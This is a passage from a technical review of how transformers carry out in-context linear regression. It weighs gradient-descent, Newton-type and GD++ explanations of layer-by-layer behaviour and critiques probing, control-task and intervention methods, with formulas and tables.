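Fu and colleagues also tested whether the implied weights lie in the span of the context inputs. For each context, they found the linear combination of the inputs closest to the implied weights and measured the difference. The difference was small even with fewer than 20 examples. With five examples in 20 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector would have on average three quarters of its squared length outside the span. With 20 or more examples, the inputs span the whole space, so any vector would pass the test.

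They present this as further validation of their proposed mechanism. But least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero also give weights in the span, as does every other method that multiplies the moment vector by powers of S. The test is evidence against methods outside this group and doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method.

### Other algorithms with the same pace

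BFGS, which estimates the inverse of S from successive gradients, fits the step counts as Iterative Newton does. When Fu and colleagues compared the transformer's errors with those of BFGS, the number of matching BFGS steps grew linearly with depth between layers 6 and 11. They therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the error, which for linear regression is given by S.

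Even an exact match of three Newton iterations per layer would not determine which operation a layer performs. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that generalises iterative Newton. One iteration of the order-n method raises the error matrix I − SM to the power n, and ordinary Newton is the case n = 2. Three Newton iterations therefore raise the error matrix to the eighth power, as does a single iteration of order eight.

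Conjugate gradient complicates the comparison. Like gradient descent, it uses only products of S with vectors, but it chooses its directions so that later steps don't undo earlier ones. The step counts that best matched each layer, based on errors, were 1, 2, 4 and 7 at layers 3 to 6, between 12 and 18 at layer 7, and between 24 and 34 at layer 8. The count still roughly doubles from layer to layer, which supports the view that the layers do more than a fixed number of first-order steps, but it reaches only the tens, not the thousands.

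This weakens one part of the argument from ill-conditioned data. Fu and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps to converge on such data, far more than 12 layers could plausibly perform. That rules out a network that takes one ordinary gradient step per layer, but not every first-order method. In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradient finishes in at most 20 steps in 20 dimensions, however badly conditioned the inputs are. Matches beyond 20 steps must therefore reflect rounding error or details of the implementation. For the ill-conditioned data, Fu and colleagues report comparisons with BFGS and a limited-memory version of it, but not with conjugate gradient.

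The contrast between BFGS and conjugate gradient also depends on how each one is run. On a quadratic error such as this one, BFGS takes the same steps as conjugate gradient if its initial Hessian approximation is the identity matrix and it always chooses the best step length. Whether a method is second-order therefore does not by itself determine how fast it converges.

### The retrained readout and the free choice of step

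The new readouts could account for some of the measured accuracy. A readout applies the same linear map in every context, so it cannot solve the regression problems by itself, but it can combine partial results from the hidden states. If the hidden state at the query held the predictions from several successive gradient steps, a readout could weight them to get a better prediction than the latest one, and the network would appear to converge faster than it does.

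This effect has limits. A weighted sum of the results of the first t gradient steps contains no higher power of S than the last result, so the readout could not turn a few gradient steps into the equivalent of many Newton iterations. Fu and colleagues also trained readouts on a 10-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, and its predictions did not improve with depth. Training a readout for each layer is therefore not enough to make a model look iterative.

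Choosing the best step for each layer also adds flexibility. Any two methods that converge to the same weights will match well if one can be stopped at any point, so a high similarity after matching is weak evidence. The matched step counts are more informative because the procedure does not force them to follow a straight line. As a check, Fu and colleagues applied the same procedure to known algorithms and found a linear trend when they matched Newton against itself and an exponential one when they matched it against gradient descent.

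Researchers could test whether a transformer's layers behave more like gradient descent or iterative Newton without counting steps. At each layer, they could estimate the share of the least-squares weight recovered at each eigenvalue s. For small s, this share is proportional to s in gradient descent and to s² in iterative Newton. A single cosine similarity averaged over all context lengths hides this difference.

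### Constructions and gradual improvement

The proof that a transformer can run iterative Newton does not explain the layer-by-layer results. In Fu and colleagues' construction, the positions of the inputs hold no information about the labels until the last five layers. Before then, a readout at the query could do no better than predict zero, so the implied weights would stay at zero through all the Newton iterations. The trained transformer improves from layer 3 onwards, so it must organise its computation differently.

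The construction also uses one layer per iteration, whereas the trained network advances by about three iterations per layer. Giannou and colleagues give a similar construction for linear attention that uses T + 3 layers for T iterations. Both constructions show that a certain depth is sufficient, but they do not limit how much a trained layer can do.

Hidden size doesn't settle the question either. Fu and colleagues found that one-head networks could imitate least squares in 20 dimensions with a hidden size of 32 or 64, but not with a smaller one. This agrees with their proof, which needs a hidden size proportional to the dimension d, but gradient descent can also run in a hidden state of that size.

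### A gradient method with second-order speed

GD++ narrows the dispute over whether transformers use gradient descent or a second-order method. It is the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found in linear-attention networks, and it also multiplies the context inputs by I − γS at each step. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proved that, with suitable settings, GD++ needs a number of layers proportional to log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number of S and ε is the permitted error. Iterative Newton has the same rate.

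The proof uses most of the layers only to transform the inputs, then takes one gradient step at the end. If γ is one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, each layer at first cuts the condition number by more than half. A condition number of 100 falls to about 45, 20, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003 over eight layers. Once it is near 1, its distance from 1 is roughly squared at each layer. When all eigenvalues are nearly equal, S is almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so one gradient step is almost exact.

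In this example, eight transforming layers and a final gradient step leave an error of about 0.3% in the weights. Iterative Newton with α equal to the inverse square of the largest eigenvalue needs about 16 iterations to reach the same error. A researcher who compared only the final errors would therefore conclude that this network performs nearly two Newton iterations per layer, although it never computes an estimate of the inverse of S.

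GD++ is fast because each layer roughly triples the highest power of S, whereas a Newton iteration only doubles it. The power grows this quickly because each layer uses inputs that the previous layers have already transformed.

Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained GD++ networks of different depths on noiseless problems with ten dimensions and 20 examples.

| Layers | Loss | Reduction from one layer fewer |
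|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.768 | |
| 2 | 0.341 | 5 times |
| 3 | 0.019 | 18 times |
| 4 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 190 times |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 870 times |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 480 times |
| 7 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 90 times |

Up to five layers, each added layer reduces the loss by a larger factor than the one before, as a second-order method would. Each row is a separately trained network that predicts with its own final layer, so this acceleration cannot come from readouts added after training.

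Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that after every layer of a transformer with linear attention, the entry where the network builds its prediction is minus the dot product of the query and a weight vector that depends only on the context. A researcher can therefore obtain each layer's weights exactly, without training a readout.

These intermediate weights do not necessarily improve at every layer. When the noise level varied between contexts, GD++ moved from predictions suited to high noise towards predictions suited to low noise, much as gradient descent does when it runs for longer. A less restricted linear transformer first improved on low-noise contexts, then became less accurate on noisier ones, especially in the last layer, so it would be misleading to read its layers as successive steps of one standard method.

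### What to call the algorithm

Vladymyrov and colleagues describe GD++ as gradient descent with preconditioning, which rescales the problem to make it easier to solve. They offer their theorem as a plausible explanation for the resemblance to Newton's method that Fu and colleagues observed. Fu and colleagues cite the same theorem as support for their own claim. The two groups agree about the convergence rate, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what to call the algorithm.

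Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, favor the second-order account. They trained linear-attention networks to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Regression is the special case where the missing block is the query's label. They simplified the trained parameters until they could read off an update rule, rather than comparing predictions. One attention head per layer was enough, and three numbers described each layer.

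The rule, GD++, was run as a separate program and reproduced the network's hidden states after each layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006 per entry. This is stronger evidence than a match between implied weights, because it covers what the network does to the context as well as what it predicts.

Lutz and colleagues argue that "gradient descent" is a poor name for this rule because the network has no explicit weight vector to optimise and its repeated transformation of the inputs resembles the Newton–Schulz method, another name for iterative Newton. They prove that the rule has second-order convergence with constants of 1/3 and 1, but their trained networks had constants of about 1 and 1.9, so the guarantee applies to the form of the rule and not directly to the networks. Their networks also had no softmax or feed-forward layers, so the result doesn't establish that the 12-layer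 transformer of Fu and colleagues uses the same rule.

### First-order methods in repeated layers

Work from 2026 on a different kind of model favours first-order methods. *Beyond What Seems Necessary (2026)* analyses a model that applies a single linear-attention layer repeatedly to refine its estimate of the weights. Training with more repetitions moves the layer towards a gradient-descent solver that works on any dataset, and improves accuracy on unfamiliar data even when the error on familiar data is already zero. The heavy-ball method in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* is also first-order. The paper's proof describes the estimate after t steps with polynomials of degree at most t, so each step adds at most one power of S.

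These findings are compatible with those for deep networks. A model that reuses the original examples at every step and updates only its weight estimate can raise the highest power of S by only one per step. A stack of layers can also transform the examples, which lets the highest power multiply from layer to layer. Implied weights cannot show whether a network does this, because they come only from predictions at the query, and the transformed examples would be in the hidden states at the context positions.

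## Decoding moments and weight estimates from hidden states

Researchers train probes on a network's hidden states to find out what it stores at the context positions and which intermediate quantities it computes. The quantity a probe is trained to recover is its target. The main difficulty in regression is that the likely targets are closely correlated, so a probe for one can partly succeed even when the network encodes only another.

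### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose a probe's target is the moment vector Xᵀy after n examples. A researcher runs the transformer on many contexts, records the hidden states after one layer, and calculates Xᵀy for each context. They then train the probe to predict Xᵀy from the hidden states, minimizing squared error. Finally, they measure the probe's error on new contexts and repeat the process for other layers.

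Squared error alone is hard to compare between context lengths. With standard normal inputs and weights in four dimensions, each component of the moment vector has a variance of 6 after one example and 1,800 after 40. Researchers therefore often report R², which here is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the target's variance.

A linear probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant. If it succeeds, the network's next layer could read the target in the same way. A non-linear probe, usually a small neural network, may do part of the calculation itself. In one dimension, for example, the least-squares weight is Xᵀy divided by S. If a hidden state holds these two numbers, a non-linear probe can compute the weight from them, even if the transformer has not done the division.

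In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) used a "Taylor probe", which falls between these two types. It fits a combination of w, w², w³ and so on that is a linear function of the hidden state. They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and hidden sizes from 2 to 32, on the one-dimensional rule y = wx. The larger transformers mostly encoded w linearly, and some encoded it quadratically. Many of the smaller ones did not encode it in either form, and powers above the second improved the probes very little.

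A network can solve this task without forming w. After one example, it could calculate (y₁/x₁)x₂, which uses the weight y₁/x₁, or (x₂/x₁)y₁, which gives the same prediction from a ratio of inputs. A probe for w can therefore fail even when the network predicts accurately.

### The moment vector and the least-squares weights

Akyürek and colleagues probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional problems for two targets, the moment vector and the shortest least-squares weight vector. They trained a separate probe for each target, layer and context length. Each probe computes

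prediction = F(Σₜ αₜWhₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state at position t and W is a learned matrix. The position weights αₜ come from a softmax over learned scores. They are the same for every context, and show where in the prompt the probe finds its target. F is either a linear layer or a two-layer network with 512 hidden units.

The moment vector became decodable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The two-layer probe did better than the linear probe for both targets. Akyürek and colleagues concluded that the transformer encodes both quantities non-linearly, unlike their hand-built networks. The two-layer probe could be completing the calculation of the weights itself, so its success at layer 12 does not show that the transformer has finished calculating them.

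The paper's abstract describes the decoded quantities as weight vectors and "moment matrices", but the moment target was the vector Xᵀy, not the matrix XᵀX. The difference matters because an algorithm that inverts XᵀX has to represent that matrix in some form, whereas Xᵀy appears in the textbook formula of every main candidate. Finding Xᵀy is therefore weak evidence about which candidate the network uses.

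The probe could not decode either target at the input layer. Its design nearly guarantees this failure, though Akyürek and colleagues took it as a sign that the probe's success at later layers was not trivial. The input layer keeps each xᵢ and its label at separate positions, and the probe averages over positions before its non-linear step. With two or more examples, it receives one weighted sum of the inputs and one of the labels, and these do not determine the sum of each input times its label.

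In short contexts, the probes put most of their position weight on the latest label, yₙ, so the hidden state there already contained a summary of the earlier examples. From four examples onwards, they spread it evenly over the labels from y₄ to yₙ. This makes sense for decoding the least-squares weights, which stop changing once there are four examples, but is strange for the moment vector, which changes with every example. Akyürek and colleagues describe the pattern for both targets together. If it does hold for the moment vector, the probe may be decoding the least-squares weights and multiplying them by a constant, because in long contexts the moment vector is roughly n times the weight vector.

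### A control that needs no context

To check how much the probes could compute by themselves, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on a task in which the true weights were always (1, 1, 1, 1). They gave it contexts with random weights and trained the same kinds of probe on its hidden states. The probes' errors were much higher than for the original transformer.

This rules out the explanation that the probes can extract the targets from any trained transformer that has received the examples. But the control transformer only had to add up the four coordinates of the query, so it could discard the earlier examples and their labels. The comparison therefore shows that a transformer keeps more information about the context when its task requires that context.

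This comparison doesn't show that the original transformer computes the moment vector and the weights in particular. A closer control would be a transformer that has to use the context for a task other than linear regression, such as returning the label of the most similar input. If the probes also succeeded there, that would suggest that both quantities can be decoded from any network that retains the examples in a suitable form.

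### How closely the two targets are correlated

Let m = Xᵀy be the moment vector. Without noise, m = Sw, and its first component is

m₁ = S₁₁w₁ + S₁₂w₂ + … + S₁dw_d.

If the inputs and weights are standard normal, S has a Wishart distribution, whose first two moments are enough to calculate how well m₁ predicts w₁. The weights are independent with variance 1, so E[m₁w₁] = E[S₁₁] = n. The variance of m₁ is

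E[m₁²] = E[S₁₁² + S₁₂² + … + S₁d²].

S₁₁ is a sum of n squared normal variables, with mean n and variance 2n, so its mean square is n² + 2n. Each of the other d − 1 entries is a sum of n products of independent normal variables, with mean square n. The total is n² + 2n + (d − 1)n = n(n + d + 1), and therefore

R² = n² / [n(n + d + 1)] = n/(n + d + 1).

The other components of m are uncorrelated with w₁ and with m₁, so a linear probe gains nothing from them.

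This formula applies to the true weights. With fewer than d examples, the least-squares weights are the projection of the true weights onto the span of the inputs. This projection has a variance of n/d per component, and its covariance with the moment vector is still n. The R² between the moment vector and the least-squares weights is therefore d/(n + d + 1).

The next table gives both values for d = 4.

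| Examples | Moment vector and true weights | Moment vector and least-squares weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A linear probe for the least-squares weights can therefore reach an R² of 0.44 after four examples, and 0.89 after 40, in a network that holds only the moment vector. A non-linear probe can do at least as well, since it can also adjust for the length of the moment vector. A linear probe for the moment vector can likewise reach the same values in a network that holds only the least-squares weights. These values, rather than zero, are the baseline for deciding whether a network holds both quantities. The two quantities are easiest to tell apart when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions.

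The correlation also affects how to interpret the order in which the targets appear. Akyürek and colleagues point out that their constructions compute the moment vector first, as the trained transformer seems to. But probes would also find the moment vector in early layers and the weights in later ones if the network gradually improved a single weight estimate, for example by running gradient descent from zero. Its first estimate would be a multiple of the moment vector, and it would never store the moment vector and the weights as separate quantities.

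### Learned representations and ridge predictions

In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) used linear probes on a task with two stages. Each label is y = w·Φ(x) plus noise, where w changes from one context to the next and Φ is a fixed neural network with one to four layers. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) for every input and then do ridge regression on the results. They trained 12-layer transformers with 20-dimensional inputs. For the probes, they pooled all positions of the same type, so one linear map had to work for every context length.

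The probing targets were Φ(xᵢ) at the input and label positions and the ridge prediction at the input positions. Errors for Φ(xᵢ) fell through the lower layers and rose again in the upper ones, while errors for the ridge prediction fell steadily. When Φ had more layers, the transformer needed more layers to compute it. In one transformer trained with a four-layer Φ, Φ(xᵢ) appeared at the input positions at layer 5 and at the label positions at layer 6, and the ridge prediction began to improve from layer 7. The copy at the label positions was less accurate than the original at the input positions.

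The ridge probe is weak evidence about which algorithm the transformers use. They predict almost as well as ridge regression, so a linear map of the last hidden state has to come close to ridge regression's predictions. At earlier layers, the probe is the same kind of retrained readout that Fu and colleagues used.

The representation probes are more informative, because Φ is not linear in the input and the transformer has to do some computation before a linear probe can recover it accurately. But a low error alone is not conclusive. If Φ has one layer and 20 outputs, each output before the final rescaling is close to max(0, z) for some standard normal z that is linear in x, and a linear function of x explains about 74% of its variance. The rise and fall across layers, and the delay for deeper versions of Φ, are harder to explain by this overlap.

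Guo and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence, where each vector depended on the three before it through a fixed representation and a linear map that changed between sequences. To learn that map, a network must pair each vector with the representation that preceded it. At each position, the probes recovered the immediately preceding representation but none of the earlier ones. The earlier representations have the same form and come from the same sequence, so the failure to recover them makes it unlikely that the probes could recover just any representation they were trained on.

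### Preconditioned inputs

Probes for XᵀX itself are much rarer than probes for weights or predictions. The closest are in von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a study of whether training on sequence prediction produces an internal optimisation algorithm, or "mesa-optimiser". The least-squares prediction for a query x can be calculated in two orders:

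(S⁻¹Xᵀy)·x = Xᵀy·(S⁻¹x).

The first order computes a weight vector, and the second transforms the query. In the two-example context from earlier, the weights (1, 2) predict 2 for the query (0, 1). Transforming the query instead gives S⁻¹x = (−1, 2), whose dot product with the moment vector (4, 3) is also 2. A network that uses the second order may therefore make the same prediction without ever representing the weights in its hidden states.

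The transformers in this study predicted sequences of vectors in which each vector sₜ was a linear function of the one before, with a different function for each sequence. Each vector is therefore the label for the previous vector and the input for predicting the next. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and context length to predict the preconditioned input (S + λI)⁻¹sₜ, where S is computed from the earlier vectors in the sequence. They approximated the inverse with six steps of Chebyshev iteration, a standard method for solving linear equations.

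The probes became more accurate with depth and context length, both in networks with six layers of linear attention and in standard transformers with softmax attention. Linear probes for the next vector in the sequence improved in the same way. Von Oswald and colleagues concluded that the networks combine gradient descent with a gradual transformation of the inputs that makes the problem better conditioned, much like GD++.

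The next-vector probes add little to this argument, because any network that builds up its prediction over several layers would show the same improvement. The preconditioning probes are more specific, but they have a confound of their own. In a long context with inputs that vary equally in all directions, S is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so S⁻¹x is close to a multiple of x, which the network receives as input. For independent standard normal inputs and λ = 0, the raw input predicts S⁻¹x with

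R² = (n − d)(n − d − 3) / [(n − 1)(n − d − 1)],

provided that n is greater than d + 3. In ten dimensions this is 0.41 after 20 examples and 0.72 after 40. The vectors in these sequences are not independent, so the exact values would differ. Still, some improvement with context length is likely in a network that merely keeps its input. The improvement with depth is better evidence, since the raw input is already present at the first layer.

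Even if a probe's score improves with depth, it needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) analyses a single attention head with random parameters. In long contexts, the head's output approaches AΣBx, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, x is the current input, and A and B are fixed transformations. Since Σ is approximately S/n, information about the moment matrix enters the hidden states without training. Random transformations would not usually produce the right target, but they could improve a probe's score.

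Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether the first layer combines each input with its label. In standard transformers, a linear probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for earlier positions. When the transformer observed only part of the system's state, which makes several past observations useful, probes recovered the vectors at positions 46 to 49 with low error. The range of decodable positions therefore matched what each task required.

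### Two neurons and one weight

*Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) looked for an encoded weight by inspecting individual neurons, without training a probe. They penalised long connections during training to make the network sparse. One of their networks was a two-layer transformer that received a single example of a one-dimensional rule, (x₁, y₁), followed by a query, so the weight is w = y₁/x₁.

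Several neurons near the end of the network were correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Two pairs of neurons (8 and 9, and 11 and 19) encoded it jointly and non-linearly. The paper contrasts this with a linear encoding that it attributes to Akyürek and colleagues, but they had found that a non-linear probe worked better.

With one example in one dimension, a joint encoding of the weight w in two neurons is weak evidence that the network calculates w. If one neuron held x₁ and the other held y₁, the pair would also determine w, even though the network had only copied its inputs. The same is true of any pair of neurons from which x₁ and y₁ can be recovered.

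### Rival methods and pretrained models

Kantamneni and colleagues probed directly for rival methods. Their transformers predicted the motion of an undamped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, from its earlier positions and velocities. Three numerical methods could make this prediction, and each uses a different matrix. If A is the matrix that describes the oscillator and Δt is the time between observations, a linear multistep method uses AΔt, a Taylor expansion uses powers of AΔt, and the exact solution uses the matrix exponential of AΔt.

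All three matrices were decodable from the hidden states, which is unsurprising because they depend only on the oscillator's frequency and the time step. For the Taylor expansion, the researchers probed for the cube of AΔt, which for this system is AΔt times a negative number. The matrix exponential, which gives the exact solution, was encoded best, and its encoding was most closely related to prediction accuracy, so the probes gave stronger evidence for it than for the other two methods. If the researchers had tested only one method, decoding its matrix could have looked like evidence for that method in particular.

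In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) looked for regression coefficients in the hidden states of TabPFN v2, a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables to predict one column from the others. They generated datasets from the rule z = αx + βy with different coefficients, gave each dataset to the model separately, and trained one probe on all the resulting hidden states. The probe failed to recover the coefficients even on its training data.

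Gupta and colleagues then combined the datasets into one large table, with an extra column identifying each row's coefficients. A probe now succeeded on held-out rows, with R² rising sharply at layer 6. They suspect that the probe recognised which dataset a row came from instead of decoding the coefficients. They excluded the extra column's hidden states, but the model's attention layers can copy information between columns. A probe that learned to associate each identifier with its coefficients would succeed on new rows from the same datasets. Leaving some coefficient pairs out of the probe's training data would test this.

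In another experiment, using the rule z = ab + c, they decoded the product ab in the middle layers and concluded that the model computes it before adding c. But ab equals z − c, and they could decode both z and c from layer 5. A linear probe can subtract c from z, so it would find ab in any hidden state that encodes both linearly.

Gupta and colleagues also found that adding hidden layers to their probes lowered R², which they interpret as evidence of a linear encoding. But a probe with hidden layers can represent nearly any function that a linear one can, so the lower scores probably reflect overfitting or training difficulties. The linear probe's success is sufficient evidence that the information is linearly available.

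### Controls that separate the targets

Changing the distribution of the inputs weakens the correlation between the moment vector and the weights. Let σᵢ be the variance of the inputs in direction i. If the directions are the same in every context, the R² between the two targets in direction i is

R²ᵢ = nσᵢ / [(n + 1)σᵢ + Σⱼσⱼ].

With four dimensions and 40 examples, R² is 0.89 when all the variances are equal. When the variance is 100 in two directions and 1 in the other two, R² is 0.93 in the high-variance directions but only 0.16 in the low-variance ones. If those directions also change from context to context, as in the ill-conditioned experiments of Fu and colleagues, R² is 0.47 for every component. A transformer trained on such inputs would therefore be a better subject for these probes.

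With ordinary inputs, a researcher can instead remove the part of one target that the other predicts. The best linear prediction of the weights from the moment vector is m/(n + d + 1), so the new target is

r = w − m/(n + d + 1).

The next table shows the scores a linear probe would get with four examples in four dimensions if the hidden state encoded the quantities exactly and linearly.

| Held in the hidden state | R² for the moment vector | R² for the weights | R² for the remainder r |
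|---|---|---|---|
| Only the moment vector | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Only the weights | 0.44 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a non-linear probe, the researcher should subtract the best non-linear prediction, which a separate network can learn from the moment vector alone.

The moment matrix S would be a useful additional target. Reversing the sign of every true weight reverses the moment vector but leaves S unchanged. If the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, S is therefore uncorrelated with both the weights and the moment vector, and a linear probe could not recover S from either. The probe would still need an untrained network as a baseline, because random attention layers carry some information about the covariance of the inputs.

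Control tasks test how much a probe can learn without help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for probes that identify parts of speech in the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

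A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the first probe's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Akyürek and colleagues used a probe with 512 hidden units for a target of four numbers, so a similar test would be worthwhile.

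The method applies directly to Gupta and colleagues' combined table, where a researcher could assign random coefficients to each dataset and see whether the probe still succeeds. It is harder to apply to contexts drawn from a continuous distribution, because no context occurs twice, so random labels would be impossible to predict. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to random labels, arguing that the best model for such a task memorises them, which makes the task a poor comparison for a real linguistic one.

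For regression, a better control target is a calculation of similar difficulty that no candidate algorithm uses. One option is the moment vector with the signs of half its terms reversed, for example y₁x₁ − y₂x₂ + y₃x₃ − y₄x₄. With standard normal inputs and an even number of examples, this is uncorrelated with both the moment vector and the true weights. If a probe recovers it as easily as the real moment vector, the probe is probably adding up separate products stored in the hidden states. The probe must be able to give some positions negative weight, which the softmax weights of Akyürek and colleagues do not allow.

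Controls can also change which layer seems to encode a target best. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but higher selectivity on the second (31.4 points against 26). Layers can also differ in how many directions their hidden states occupy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a measure of this number for TabPFN on regression data fell from 79 in the first block to about 9.5 two blocks later, then gradually rose. A linear probe has fewer directions to combine in a layer whose hidden states occupy fewer directions, so its score can change between layers for reasons unrelated to any step of a regression algorithm.

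## Whether the decoded quantities take part in the computation

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information about a quantity, but not that later layers use it. A failed probe does not rule out an algorithm, because a network may run the algorithm without storing the quantity. Intervening on a hidden state and measuring the effect on the predictions gives stronger evidence, as does reading the algorithm from the trained parameters.

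### Two ways a probe can mislead

Suppose the hidden state at the query has three coordinates. Two hold the least-squares weights, the third holds the prediction, and the readout uses only the third. A linear probe would recover the weights perfectly, but changing them would not affect the output. Such unused quantities are plausible in a transformer because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a quantity can remain there after its last use.

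A network can also run gradient descent without storing a weight vector, as the linear-attention construction of von Oswald and colleagues does. In the two-example context, its first step predicts 0.75 for the query (0,1) and replaces the labels with the remaining errors, 0 and 1.25. A second step adds 0.25 × (0×0 + 1.25×1) = 0.3125, raising the prediction to 1.0625. Two steps of gradient descent give the weights (1.3125, 1.0625), so the construction's prediction matches that of gradient descent exactly, but the context positions hold only inputs and errors.

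A probe for the weights would fail at every position of this network, so its failure would not rule out gradient descent. Probing for the remaining errors at the context positions would be a better test.

In linear attention, whether the moment vector is computed can depend on the order in which the software multiplies terms. A layer multiplies the labels, the context inputs and the query together. If the program multiplies the labels by the inputs first, it forms the moment vector (4,3) and then takes its dot product with the query. If it multiplies the inputs by the query first, it forms the dot products 0 and 1 instead. The parameters and hidden states are the same either way.

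### Patching one context into another

The standard intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on two contexts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves towards the first run's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the copied state may carry correlated variables with it or be incompatible with the rest of the second context, and that another part of the network may do the same job and hide the effect. The work recommends control interventions that patch unrelated states.

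Correlated variables are a particular problem in regression because the weights and the moment vector usually change together. A researcher could separate them by choosing contexts that change one but not the other. For example, the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) with labels 1 and 2 give the same least-squares weights as the running example, (1,2), but a moment vector of (1,2) instead of (4,3).

Suppose a researcher copies the relevant hidden state from this context into the running example. If later layers use it as a weight vector, the prediction for (0,1) stays at 2. If they use it as a moment vector and multiply it by the inverse of the running example's S, the weights become (−1,3) and the prediction rises to 3.

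### Setting the weight by hand

Kantamneni and colleagues define an intermediate as a quantity that a network uses in its computation but that is neither an input nor an output. For the one-dimensional rule y = wx, the intermediate is w. They propose four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a particular method:

1. The hidden states encode the method's intermediate.
2. Predictions are better where the encoding is better.
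3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state.
4. Changing the intermediate in a hidden state changes the output as the method predicts.

They describe the first two criteria as correlational, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. For the third, they run a probe in reverse, predicting the hidden state from w and w². They argue that there is no clear reason for a network to devote a hidden state to a quantity it does not use. But this test changes nothing in the network, and a hidden state could depend entirely on w without affecting the output, so the result is better understood as another correlation.

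For the fourth criterion, they used the reverse probe to calculate the hidden state that corresponds to w = 0.5. They inserted this state for every sequence and divided the resulting prediction by the query. In one dimension this ratio is the implied weight, so a successful intervention should make it 0.5 in every context.

The intervention succeeded in four of the 25 transformers, partly succeeded in five and failed in 16. In networks with a quadratic encoding, the implied weights included both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square. A general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

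The four successes are good evidence that later layers use a stored quantity closely related to w. If that quantity were the moment Σxᵢyᵢ, and the network then divided it by the context's own Σxᵢ², the implied weight would be only approximately 0.5. With inputs spread evenly over their range, the implied weight would vary by about 11% between contexts of 64 examples. The spread of the implied weights could therefore help distinguish a stored w from a stored moment.

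The 16 failures are harder to interpret. Many of the smaller networks did not encode w and may have used the ratio of two inputs instead. In other networks, the reverse probe may have produced an inaccurate hidden state, or later layers may have recovered w from elsewhere. All the networks had a single attention head and no layer normalisation, and the data had no noise.

### Interventions on the oscillator

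In their oscillator experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues could decode the matrices of all three candidate methods, so they used interventions to choose between them. They replaced a hidden state with one reconstructed from each matrix in turn. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average, compared with 11 for each of the other two. The errors were also about a tenth as large as with the other matrices. When they changed the time step used to calculate the matrices, the matrix exponential again gave the most accurate predictions for the new step.

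They also checked whether the other two matrices might be decodable only because of their relation to the matrix exponential. They generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and probed them for the other matrices. The scores were close to those from the real networks, so the earlier probing results are weak evidence that the networks use the other methods.

The interventions are better evidence of which matrix the networks use than of how they calculate it. For an undamped oscillator, the matrix exponential maps each position and velocity to the next, so least squares would find the same matrix by regressing each observation on the one before. A network could therefore estimate it from the context with an ordinary regression algorithm, without computing an exponential.

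The evidence was much weaker for damped oscillators, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of the variance of a hidden state, compared with 78% without damping.

### Testing the regression layers separately

Guo and colleagues tested whether a transformer's upper layers perform regression by themselves, using an experiment they call pasting. Their probes had suggested that the lower layers compute a fixed representation of each input and the upper layers then fit a linear rule to it. They took a transformer trained with a three-layer representation, split it at layer 4, and gave the upper part ordinary 20-dimensional linear problems with no representation to compute.

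The upper layers normally receive hidden states, not raw prompts, so Guo and colleagues added a small trainable embedding in front of them. The combined network had nearly the lowest possible error when the embedding was a one-layer transformer. A one-layer transformer trained alone had an error of about 1.01, no better than always predicting zero. It does badly because the prompt keeps inputs and labels at separate positions, and one layer is not enough to pair them and then fit a rule.

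Two simpler, linear embeddings also gave reasonable but not optimal predictions. The better of the two placed a copy of each input beside its label, which is the arrangement the upper layers would receive if the lower layers copy representations to the label positions.

This experiment is stronger evidence for a division of labour than the probes alone, because the upper layers had to solve new problems without the lower layers. The embedding might still contribute more in combination with the upper layers than it does alone, which could be tested by putting the same embedding in front of untrained upper layers. The experiment also does not identify the regression algorithm or show whether the upper layers store a moment vector or a weight estimate.

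### Summaries that steer later layers
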